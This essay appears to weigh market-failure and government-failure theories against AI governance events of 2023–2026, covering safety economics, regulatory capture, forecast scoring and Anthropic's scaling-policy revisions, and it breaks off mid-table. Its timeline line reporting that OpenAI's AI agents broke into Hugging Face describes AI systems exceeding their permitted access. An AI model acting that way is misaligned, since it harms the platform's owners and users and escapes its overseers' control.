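# Market failure or government failure: testing two theories of AI governance against events, 2023–2026

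## What market failure and government failure mean

A market failure occurs when people and firms, trading freely in their own interests, reach an outcome that leaves society worse off than it could be. A government failure occurs when public bodies try to correct such an outcome but fail, or make it worse. Economists had worked out most of the theory of market failure by about 1970. The theory of government failure developed more slowly, from work on lobbying, regulation, economic planning and bureaucracy published between 1965 and 1990.

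Both theories now apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of private companies build the most capable systems and governments decide how far to constrain them. On the market-failure view, companies left to compete will take more risk than is good for society, because others suffer much of the harm. On the government-failure view, officials will often fail to correct that problem or will make it worse, because they have limited knowledge and follow their own incentives.

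### Why a firm buys too little safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Aircraft noise is a standard example, since the airline sells the flight but the people under the flight path hear the noise. Firms produce too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what helps them. Safety helps outsiders, so firms tend to spend too little on it.

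Suppose a firm is about to release a product that has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident. If the accident happens, the firm will lose $100 million to lawsuits and departing customers, and strangers will bear the other $900 million. The firm can buy rounds of safety testing at $3 million each, and each round lowers the risk by less than the one before.

| Round of testing | Risk after it | Expected harm avoided, everyone | Expected harm avoided, firm only |
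|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | $40m | $4m |
| 2 | 4% | $20m | $2m |
| 3 | 3% | $10m | $1m |
| 4 | 2.6% | $4m | $0.4m |
| 5 | 2.4% | $2m | $0.2m |

The firm stops after one round of testing because the second would cost it $3 million and save it only $2 million. Four rounds would be best for society, since testing and expected harm together cost $38 million with four rounds and $63 million with one. The firm's sensible choice therefore wastes $25 million, even though nobody in the example is reckless or misinformed. A firm that bought all four rounds would end up $5.6 million worse off, on average, than a rival that stopped at one, so competition gives firms a reason to stop at one. A firm also can't lose more than it owns, so its share of the harm shrinks once the harm exceeds its worth. A company worth $1 billion that caused a $100 billion accident would bear at most 1 percent of the harm.

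Charles Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, a paper for the RAND Corporation that a law and economics journal published the following year, gives the general condition. Output is at its best level when

cost of the last unit = its value to the buyer + its value to everyone else.

For the fourth round of testing, the two values on the right are $0.4 million and $3.6 million. Their total of $4 million exceeds the $3 million cost, but the firm counts only the $0.4 million.

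When the buyer's own share of the value shrinks to nothing, the good is a public good. Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, defines a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. National defense is the usual example, and Olson points out that, despite patriotism, no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions. His definition always refers to a particular group, so a tariff is a public good for the industry that lobbied for it but a burden on that industry's customers. Published research on how to detect dangerous behavior in an AI system is a public good among AI companies, each of which would be glad for another to pay for it.

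Markets can also fail because of hidden information, which exists when one side of a deal knows something that matters to the other side and the other side cannot check it. If customers could see how many rounds of testing the firm had bought, some would pay extra for four, and the firm would recover part of the cost. Since they cannot, careful and careless firms get the same price. Wolf gives hidden information only a few lines in a longer list that also includes industries where one giant producer is cheapest and markets that distribute income unfairly. It probably deserves more attention for AI, because regulators face the problem as much as customers do.

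### Why officials may do no better

Olson's book is about which groups manage to organize. Members of a large group benefit from its success whether or not they help, and each one's contribution is too small to change the result. If they are rational and self-interested, they all leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's stake can be big enough to justify paying for the effort. Suppose a rule gives each of five firms $100 million and costs each of 250 million consumers $4. The consumers lose $1 billion in total, twice what the firms gain, but no consumer would bother to fight over $4, while each firm would hire a lobbyist to protect its $100 million. Economists say such a policy has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, and they expect it to survive far more often than its merits warrant.

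Olson's evidence mainly shows which groups lobbied in Washington, not how often they won. Of 1,247 organizations in an index of lobbying reports from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Olson argued that a single industry is a small group and often wins its tariff or tax loophole. Business as a whole has as much trouble organizing as any other large group, and it failed to stop the growth of social-welfare laws and progressive taxation. By this reasoning, a company is more likely to win a little-noticed exemption than to defeat a measure that the whole country is arguing about.

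George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), described regulation as an exchange between political parties and industry. Governments have the legal power to coerce, which no firm has, and parties need votes and money, which an industry can supply. Most voters never learn what the resulting favor costs them, because finding out would cost them more than the favor does. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that rules or agencies come to serve the firms they are supposed to govern, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase doesn't appear in his article.

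Stigler expected industries to want control over the entry of rivals more than any other favor. American oil quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have been equally content with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that it preferred the quotas because refiners would have had to share cash with every newcomer. He also observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

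Stigler's statistical tests gave mixed support to his thesis. In the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits on trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the railroads specialized in long hauls that trucks could not threaten, and where the roads were better. Those three factors account for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His tests on occupational licensing were weaker, and he called them "not robust." An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Wolf objects that industries often take over an agency once it is running, but legislatures seldom create one unless somebody has argued that the market was failing.

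The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder version of Stigler's theory (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms, because they handle the paperwork more easily. American drug approval puts small innovators at a disadvantage in this way, and the banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but drove out many small ones. Peltzman's version is harder to refute than Stigler's, and it leaves open whether such a rule is worth having.

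Capture involves officials who serve the wrong people, but Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that policy can go wrong even when officials want exactly what society wants. A plan suffers from time inconsistency when it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes. For example, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain might announce that it will put up no dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, it will make sense to protect them, so they build there and the government puts up the dams and levees.

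What people do today depends partly on the policy they expect tomorrow. An official who waits until tomorrow and then chooses the best available policy treats today's behavior as fixed, and so ignores how that expectation affected it. Choosing the best option at each step gives the best overall result only if the expectation had no effect on behavior, or if the effect made no difference to anyone's welfare. Otherwise, a rule set in advance does better. In Kydland and Prescott's model of the whole economy, officials who make the best decision each year end up with too much inflation and no less unemployment.

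The officials in the model weigh the entire future, so short-sightedness is not the cause. The problem is that nothing obliges their successors to honor the plan. A company that promises to stop work if its product proves dangerous will likewise be tempted to break that promise once the product is finished and customers are waiting. A broken promise, taken alone, is therefore weak evidence for either theory over the other.

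Wolf uses "nonmarket failure" for cases where an organization is funded by taxes or donations instead of sales and its incentives pull its results away from what society would prefer. Such an organization usually has no competitor and no profit-and-loss account, and its product, such as national security, is hard to measure. It therefore sets internal goals to judge its staff by, which Wolf calls "internalities," and those goals drift from the public purpose. In one of his examples, from fiscal 1972, Navy spending targets had gone up by more than $400 million. The Chief of Naval Operations told his commanders to find ways to spend the money and warned that any shortfall might cost them programs the following year.

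He adapts the earlier condition to fit:

cost of the last unit + cost of the agency's own goals = its value to everyone.

A market leaves out benefits that go to other people. A government agency may count all of those benefits and still produce the wrong amount at too high a cost, because pursuing its own goals raises its costs. Wolf adds that policies can have unanticipated side effects in other areas, as when an American embargo on soybean exports in 1973 complicated talks over military bases in Japan. He also argues that politicians are rewarded much more for publicizing a problem and passing a remedy than for making the remedy work, and so discount the future more steeply than society does. That last claim matters most for risks that are years away. Wolf supports it with a few American programs of the 1960s and 1970s, and he concedes that his theory can predict the direction of these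 failures much more easily than their size.

Political scientist Terry Moe based his account of how agencies are designed on political uncertainty, the fact that the people who hold public power today cannot know who will hold it next. They expect to lose it eventually, so they give a new agency procedures and protections that a hostile successor will struggle to remove. Their opponents, whose votes they often need, bargain for features that will slow the agency down. Moe wrote in 1989 that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective," as quoted in the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*.

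Moe's protective structures partly solve Kydland and Prescott's problem because they bind later officials, but they also make it hard for an agency to adapt when its subject changes fast. A president who acts by executive order avoids that delay but takes on the opposite risk, political turnover, because a successor can undo the work with another order.

### Why both can be true at once

Wolf traces both kinds of failure to the same source, a gap between a decision's costs and benefits to the people who make it and its costs and benefits to everyone. Finding this gap in a market doesn't show that government is free of it, or the reverse. The firm in the example buys too little testing whether its regulator is good or bad. A law that made it buy all four rounds would save $25 million if the law cost nothing to run. The law would still be worth having if paperwork and delay cost $10 million,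 but at $30 million it would do more damage than the market failure it was meant to correct, even though that failure was real.

In *Information and Efficiency*, Harold Demsetz (1969) called comparing a flawed institution with an ideal one the "nirvana approach". He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other, and warned against assuming that the grass is always greener on the other side, in a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023). The warning applies to anyone who concludes from companies' underinvestment in safety that a government agency would do better, or from botched regulations that companies would do well without any.

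Wolf says that there is no general answer to whether market failure or government failure is larger, so the question has to be settled case by case. Wolf (1987), in *Market and Non-Market Failures*, adds that the choice is never between pure markets and pure government, because every actual system combines the two. AI governance combines them when a company makes a voluntary promise to a government, or when a public laboratory tests private models.

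### Timeline, 2023–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 19, 2023 | The AI company Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety |
| November 2023 | The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismisses chief executive Sam Altman, who returns within days |
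| September 29, 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| June 3, 2025 | The US government renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a narrower law on AI transparency |
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws |
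| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's revised policy drops its pledge to pause development if safeguards fall short |
| July 11–13, 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| September 29, 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI controls |

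## Eight predictions and how to score them

The news in any week includes companies cutting corners and agencies mishandling rules, so supporters of either theory can find evidence for it. A fair test needs predictions specific enough to turn out wrong. The table lists four predictions from each theory and, for each prediction, an event that would count against it. The "mission-bound body" in the third row is an organization that owes its duty to a public purpose instead of to investors, like the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The "statute" in the fifth row is a law that a legislature has passed.

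| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Market failure | 1. Companies loosen costly limits that their rivals do not share | A company keeps such a limit for years while its rivals ignore it |
| Market failure | 2. Companies keep unchecked promises where that is cheap and visible, and neglect them where it is costly or hidden | Companies keep costly, hidden promises about as well as cheap, visible ones |
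| Market failure | 3. The need for capital weakens a mission-bound body's control of a company | A company raises very large sums and the body keeps its powers and uses them |
| Market failure | 4. Companies put third parties at risk, and a company that slows down alone does not hold out | Harm stays with those who accepted the risk, or a lone slowdown lasts while rivals carry on |
| Government failure | 5. Measures without a statute behind them fall when power changes hands | A new government of the other party leaves them in place |
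| Government failure | 6. Governments rename and redirect agencies to suit current priorities | An agency keeps its name and its task through a change of government |
| Government failure | 7. Rules tilt toward well-organized firms | A rule passes over the large AI companies' united opposition and costs them more than their small rivals |
| Government failure | 8. Officials favor short-term national or military advantage, and act on distant risks only after a visible incident | A government accepts a real cost to reduce a distant risk before anything has gone wrong |

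Most of the reasoning comes from Olson, Stigler, Kydland and Prescott, Moe and Wolf, who were not writing about AI. A prediction counts for more if somebody applied it to AI before the events, and the written evidence that somebody did is stronger for some predictions than for others.

### Forecasts about companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, researchers affiliated with OpenAI, made a careful early statement of the market-failure case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), more than three years before ChatGPT. They began with the forces that normally keep a company careful: customers who will pay more for a safe product, courts that make the company pay for harm, and regulation. All of these looked weaker to them in AI than in other industries. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and some of the people at risk are not customers.

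Care also costs money. Testing takes staff, a self-driving car with a speed limit performs less well, and a company earns nothing from a facial recognition system it refuses to build. Care takes time too, and this matters most to the argument because the harm from a delay depends on what rivals do. If the first company to market keeps most of the customers, a company that spends (say) six more months on testing may lose the market to one that doesn't. All the companies might prefer that everybody took the six months, and each might still skip them. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier: companies trust one another, gain a lot when all cooperate, lose little when a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and lose a lot when everybody cheats. The predictions about costly limits and lone slowdowns apply where those conditions fail, above all where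 a careful company loses heavily if its rivals don't follow.

The three researchers said they were analysing "more pessimistic scenarios" and not predicting that this would happen. They treated companies as pure profit-seekers only to see the worst case, and warned that making this assumption could help bring it about. Late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneer's spending, and if being first brings no advantage, companies have little reason to rush. The forecast is therefore conditional and holds when several companies run close together and the lead is worth having. A company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed. If such a company loosened its limits anyway, the event would fit the wording of the prediction but not its explanation.

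By autumn 2023 the argument had moved to safety frameworks, in which a company states what dangerous abilities its current safeguards can handle and when it would pause until they improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called them responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it also expected voluntary commitments to prove insufficient, which its critics tended to overlook. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, another advocate thought that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's made a pause more likely, but did not regard them as a substitute for regulation.

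The sharpest criticism came in October from Campos, who had spent about ten months on AI standards committees. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) objected to what he called the white knight clause, which allows a company to continue past a danger point if it believes that less careful rivals are about to get there anyway. He found the clause in the general proposal and, in a weaker form, in Anthropic's policy, and wrote that it was "effectively killing commitments," since every company considers itself one of the good ones. He made a market-failure forecast that companies, given their record, would not adopt ambitious policies without government intervention. He also made a government-failure forecast that companies would lobby for a weak version of the policies as law, and that officials would accept it because the details that separate a weak version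 from a strong one are hard to see from outside.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, disagreed. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger 2023) describes the policies as pauses with a stated condition for resuming. Companies would promise to stop at certain levels of capability, governments would see the system working and turn it into law, and eventually no company could scale up a model capable of seizing control without first showing that it understood the model's inner workings. He presented this as one way things could go well, not as what he expected by default. He argued that companies would sign because the strictest terms applied only to future models, and people give up future value more readily than present value. For the same reason, the promise becomes harder to keep once the future model exists, which is an example of Kydland and Prescott's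 time inconsistency.

The two men disagreed about companies less than the titles of their posts suggest. Replying under Campos's post, Hubinger's side conceded that the existing policies were insufficient and said the real question was whether enacting them would make stronger rules easier or harder to pass later. They expected new chances to legislate to keep arising as AI became more important to the economy. A critic commenting under Hubinger's post came closest to the prediction about lone slowdowns. He wrote that a company that pauses alone faces the same competitive pressure as before, first not to pause at all and then to end the pause as fast as possible.

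Forecasts about capital and control came later and relied less on theory. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, the $6.6 billion invested in OpenAI in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional structure. Anyone who predicted a restructuring after that could have based the forecast on the contract rather than on reasoning about incentives.

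### Forecasts about governments

Within two days of President Biden signing his executive order on AI, Wolfe (2023) wrote in *Safety First*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, that executive orders are "always vulnerable" to a new president. She gave the point half a sentence and no argument, but it is a plain early statement of the turnover prediction. The same column includes a contrasting forecast, that the order was strong enough to bind the industry. It quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who feared that agencies would use the order to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime."

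*The Biden Executive Order on AI* (Abbott 2023), published two days later on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, argued directly from the theory of government failure. Like Demsetz, Abbott wanted a comparison of real alternatives, and he objected that nobody had made one for AI. He expected heavy costs. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, might attack large firms for useful innovations, and other agencies might write rules on harms to workers and consumers that no one had shown to exist. He did not assess the national security sections, because he considered national security a core task of government and claimed no expertise in it. The costs he predicted depended on agencies carrying out the order, which lasted less than fifteen months, so his forecast was never fully tested.

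Abbott's complaint also conflicts with the prediction that rules favor well-organized firms. He thought the order's section on competition would artificially favor small businesses at the expense of large, efficient ones. Other writers who share his distrust of officials expect the reverse. If either result counted as confirmation, the prediction couldn't fail, so the table specifies one direction.

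The revocation of Biden's 2023 AI safety order became easier to predict over time. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* lists the forecasts by date. Donald Trump promised on December 2, 2023 to cancel the order if he won, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. After the November election, many of the listed analysts expected a repeal, and Oliver Roberts correctly named January 2025. Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* (2024), a law firm's briefing from the month of the election, said the order was vulnerable because it lacked the durability of legislation. It also mentions fears that the new administration would dismantle the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. More than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to protect the institute by statute.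 The administration kept the institute but renamed it in June 2025, so anyone who had forecast a new name and new priorities was closer than anyone who had forecast abolition.

By 2024, some opponents of AI regulation were defending the prediction about distant risks. They argued that officials would ignore the risk of a global catastrophe because nearly all the damage would fall outside their own country or after the next election. They pointed to nuclear technology, where governments raced to build weapons but held back nuclear power. They expected governments to regulate AI on behalf of organized groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, while pressing ahead with military uses. Their critics replied that restricting commercial AI and funding military AI are separate decisions, and that slowing companies would also slow armies because both draw on the same research.

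Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more technical reason to expect officials to lag. Many rules for advanced AI apply to any model above some threshold. Companies then learned to get much of a model's ability from a later stage of training, in so-called reasoning models, and several thresholds drafted before that change would have missed models that were clearly among the most capable. Fixed thresholds can also become too broad, since one that covers only the largest companies today will cover small firms in a few years. Ball proposed that government license competing private bodies to certify AI developers, and that developers who signed up be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He added safeguards against a race to the bottom, evidently to guard against market failure within his remedy for government failure.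 His paper appeared in April 2025, after the Biden order had been revoked, so it counts as a forecast only of later events.

### How far an event should move opinion

An event can agree with a theory and still be poor evidence for it, if people who reject the theory expected the event as well. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability that one view gave to the event, divided by the probability that the other gave to it, and it enters a simple rule:

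posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds between the two views before the event, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The probabilities in the following two cases are illustrative.

Suppose a president cancels an order issued by a predecessor from the other party, as he promised in his campaign. Someone who holds the government-failure view might have given this a probability of 0.8. The market-failure view includes no special theory of presidents, but someone who holds it would have known about the promise and might have given 0.6. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so a reader who began with even odds should move to 4 to 3 in favor of the government-failure view, or a probability of 57 percent. This is a small change, even though the theory predicted the event correctly. If the president had kept the order, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.4, and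 the same reader should have made a larger change, from 50 to 33 percent.

Suppose that a company adopts a costly limit, its rivals decline to match it, and within a year the company drops it. On the market-failure view, the probability of this might be 0.8. The government-failure view alone implies no probability, because it is about officials. But many people who hold it also believe that customers and reputation will keep companies careful without regulation, and someone confident of that might say 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so a reader who started at even odds would move to 8 to 1 in favor of the market-failure view, or 89 percent. A reader who started at 9 to 1 against it would end at 9 to 8 against it, so two reasonable people can still disagree after seeing the same strong evidence. The event is evidence only against the belief about customers and reputation, so a reader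 can fully accept it and still distrust officials as much as before.

### Scoring a forecast that has a number

When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25.

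One forecast of this kind concerned the Biden order. On January 19, 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), a question on whether anyone would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. The combined forecast of the 31 participants was 88.5 percent at the close. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) describes as fulfilling a campaign promise. The Brier score is (0.885 − 1)², or about 0.013.

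That is an excellent score but rather weak evidence of foresight. The forecasters could revise their figures until the end, by which time Trump had won on a platform that included the repeal. The question was also generous, since it covered any material amendment by any president over almost five years. A forecaster in January 2024 might, for example, have given Trump an even chance of winning, a 90 percent chance of canceling the order if he won, and a Democratic president a 10 percent chance of amending it. That forecast comes to 50 percent and scores 0.25. Nearly all of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.013 would then come from learning who had won the election, which the theory of government failure does not predict. The betting exchange Kalshi opened its market, *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024), only on November 9, four days after the vote.

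Courts could also have struck down part of the order for reasons unrelated to turnover. In December 2024, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, gave an 11 percent chance that courts would reject the order's rule requiring companies to report large computing clusters (*Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2*).

The 2023 dispute over scaling policies also led to a prediction market. Hubinger thought there was a real chance that Anthropic's security commitments would force it to stop. Oliver Habryka, an opponent, doubted it and set up a Manifold market on a halt of a month or longer, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, to be resolved by what the two of them agreed had happened. The price was 21 percent in February 2025 and 11 percent in October. By April 2026 it was near zero, according to Mowshowitz (2026),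 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

A final No would give the skeptics a good score but would not settle the dispute. Habryka's side had said from the start that the security conditions were a checklist that the company could complete whenever it liked. A No could mean that Anthropic finished the checklist in time, in which case the commitment worked, or that it would have changed the rule before it had to pause, in which case the commitment had no effect.

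A market price is also weak evidence when hardly anyone has traded. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* runs to the end of 2026 and counts only steps taken for safety. In May 2026 it stood at 25 percent, with only three traders.

OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 shows that a forecast's score can depend on how a term is defined. The nonprofit became a foundation with about a quarter of the stock in a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Struct's *OpenAI becomes a for profit in 2025* counted a change to any public benefit corporation as Yes. A trader on Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?* objected that the nonprofit still had the sole power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. A third market, Manifold's *Will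 the for-profit arm of OpenAI be shut down or otherwise separated* from the nonprofit before 2026, stood at 11 percent that November. That was a good forecast if the nonprofit's control of the board means the two never separated, but a very poor one if dividing them into two entities counts as separation.

| Question | Forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order revoked or materially amended before November 2028 | 88.5% | 0.013 | 0.783 | Yes, January 2025 |
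| Anthropic pauses for a month over its security commitments | 21% (February 2025) | 0.624 | 0.044 | Near-certain No by April 2026 |
| The same | 11% (October 2025) | 0.792 | 0.012 | The same |
| OpenAI's for-profit arm closes or separates before 2026 | 11% (November 2025) | 0.792 | 0.012 | Depends on "separates" |
| A major technology company publicly pauses or limits AI work over safety before 2027 | 25% (May 2026) | 0.563 | 0.063 | Open until the end of 2026 |

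### Hindsight, loose wording and linked events

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, many people recalled having expected it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, asked others to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post looked for an earlier statement by Yudkowsky to that effect and found none. Another then recalled Yudkowsky making such predictions in 2024 to a gathering of more than 30 people, which is much stronger evidence for those who were there than for anyone else. The commenter contrasted this with Mikhail Samin, who had published an essay in November 2025 arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long and costly pause.

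Even a prediction's written date needs checking. Improve the News dates one law firm's prediction that Trump would revoke the order "by February" to February 14, 2025. Trump had revoked it more than three weeks earlier, so either the date or the prediction is wrong.

Vague wording does as much damage as faulty memory. Campos complained that Anthropic's policy called certain dangers unlikely without saying whether this meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. He pointed out that if an "unlikely" accident happens, nobody can tell whether the company was careless or unlucky. Policy forecasts have the same problem. Critics of government in November 2023 could have claimed success whether the Biden order stifled the industry, favored big firms, favored small ones, or vanished.

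Much of the dispute over Anthropic's revision is about what the company had promised. An employee wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and that, under its text, Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not adhering to similar ones. A commenter on Habryka's side said in the discussion of that piece that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. This disagreement will stall any test of whether Anthropic broke its word. The prediction in the table is only about whether a burdensome limit that rivals did not share was still in force, and the two sides agree on that.

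The end of the Biden order, the renaming of the AI Safety Institute and the challenge to state AI laws all came from the government produced by one election, so they are not three separate confirmations. Someone who already knew about the first would have found the other two less surprising. The likelihood ratios for the later events should therefore use probabilities that take the earlier ones as given, and those probabilities are likely to be closer together under the two views. If each event were treated as independent and given a ratio of 1.33, the product would be about 2.4. The mistake would matter far more with ratios of 8, where the product is 512.

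Companies also copy one another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Changes made for that reason would not be independent tests of the theory. But the market-failure view leads us to expect such copying, so together these changes deserve some weight as a single piece of evidence.

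### Base rates, and what counts as a hit

The larger difficulty is that the two views mostly concern different actors. A company dropping a safeguard is no evidence for or against the claim that officials serve organized interests, and the renaming of an agency is little evidence about whether competition makes companies careless. Each view therefore has to first predict events in its own domain better than their base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. The base rate for the turnover prediction is how often presidents revoke their predecessors' orders on any subject.

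A theory's predictions can be right most of the time and still score worse than the base rate. Suppose, again for illustration, that events of some kind happen 60 percent of the time, and that a theory leads its followers to say 80 percent. If six events out of ten occur, the followers' average Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.24 of someone with no theory who says 60 percent each time. If eight out of ten occur, the followers do better, with 0.16 against 0.20. The two forecasts tie at seven. With only a handful of AI companies and one change of American government to go on, the record will seldom be enough to tell a rate of six in ten from one of eight in ten, so the scores can serve as little more than a check on the reasoning.

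A prediction is a hit if its conditions arose between 2023 and 2026 and the expected outcome followed, as a reader of the table would have understood it beforehand. It is a miss if the conditions arose and the outcome didn't follow. Each half of a two-part prediction, such as the one about third parties and lone slowdowns, gets its own verdict. A hit that was likely from the base rate alone still counts, but it is only weak evidence for the theory.

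The verdict is undecided if the conditions never arose, if the deciding facts are private, or if a careful reader could count the event either way. The prediction about hidden promises is especially likely to end up undecided, because outsiders can't tell a company that ran a safety test and published nothing from one that never ran the test.

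## How competition changed the companies' safety frameworks

The first prediction is that companies loosen costly limits their rivals do not share. It is one of the easier predictions to check because safety frameworks are public, so anyone can compare old and new versions. A mathematical model of the idea predates the first framework by almost ten years.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

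A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much ability counts compared with cutting corners.

Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 start at total safety (s = 1), and neither knows its own ability or its rival's. If one cuts s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent. The prize is worth 1, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.01. The cut also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting, and the same is true of its rival. Each further cut makes winning worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain and loss from a further cut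 are both 0.005, so both teams stop there, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

The general result for teams in this state of ignorance is s = µ / (e × n), where n is the number of teams, or total safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With five teams, s falls to 0.2. A team that has only one chance in five of winning bears less of the risk from its own carelessness. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

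| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's ability | Every team knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. Less obviously, so does more information, as the last column shows. When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of 0.3, the most it can take without falling behind a runner-up that takes none.

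The AI industry breaks several of the model's assumptions. The model has one race with one winner, but AI companies sell competing models at the same time and release new ones every few months, so a company that loses its lead may soon regain it. The model also assumes that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, though some safeguards slow a company very little and a few help sell the product. These two differences suggest less danger than the table does, but two others suggest more. In the model, a disaster hurts only the teams, and hurts them all equally, while a real company can leave much of the harm to outsiders. And in the model only the winner can cause a disaster, while in reality a careless company in third place can cause one too.

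The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model suggests that companies will keep their precautions when they are well ahead and give them up when rivals are close. Armstrong and colleagues also describe how this decline might happen in practice, with each team gradually lowering its precautions in response to the others. The teams in their model make no promises to one another, and a safety framework is an attempt to add a public promise that rivals can see and copy.

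### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2025

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more, so the conditions that would require a pause remained vague.

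Anthropic's safety framework had an escape clause from the start. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly toward catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen its limits in consultation with governments. The wording later became more permissive. Before the 2026 rewrite, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if any other developer, not only a rogue state, passed a danger point without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

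The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what the company altered each time.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; the company must argue that each model is well below the thresholds | Full assessments every six months instead of three; fixed test methods dropped; an early threshold for autonomy now prompts more tests, not stricter safeguards |
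| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programs | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
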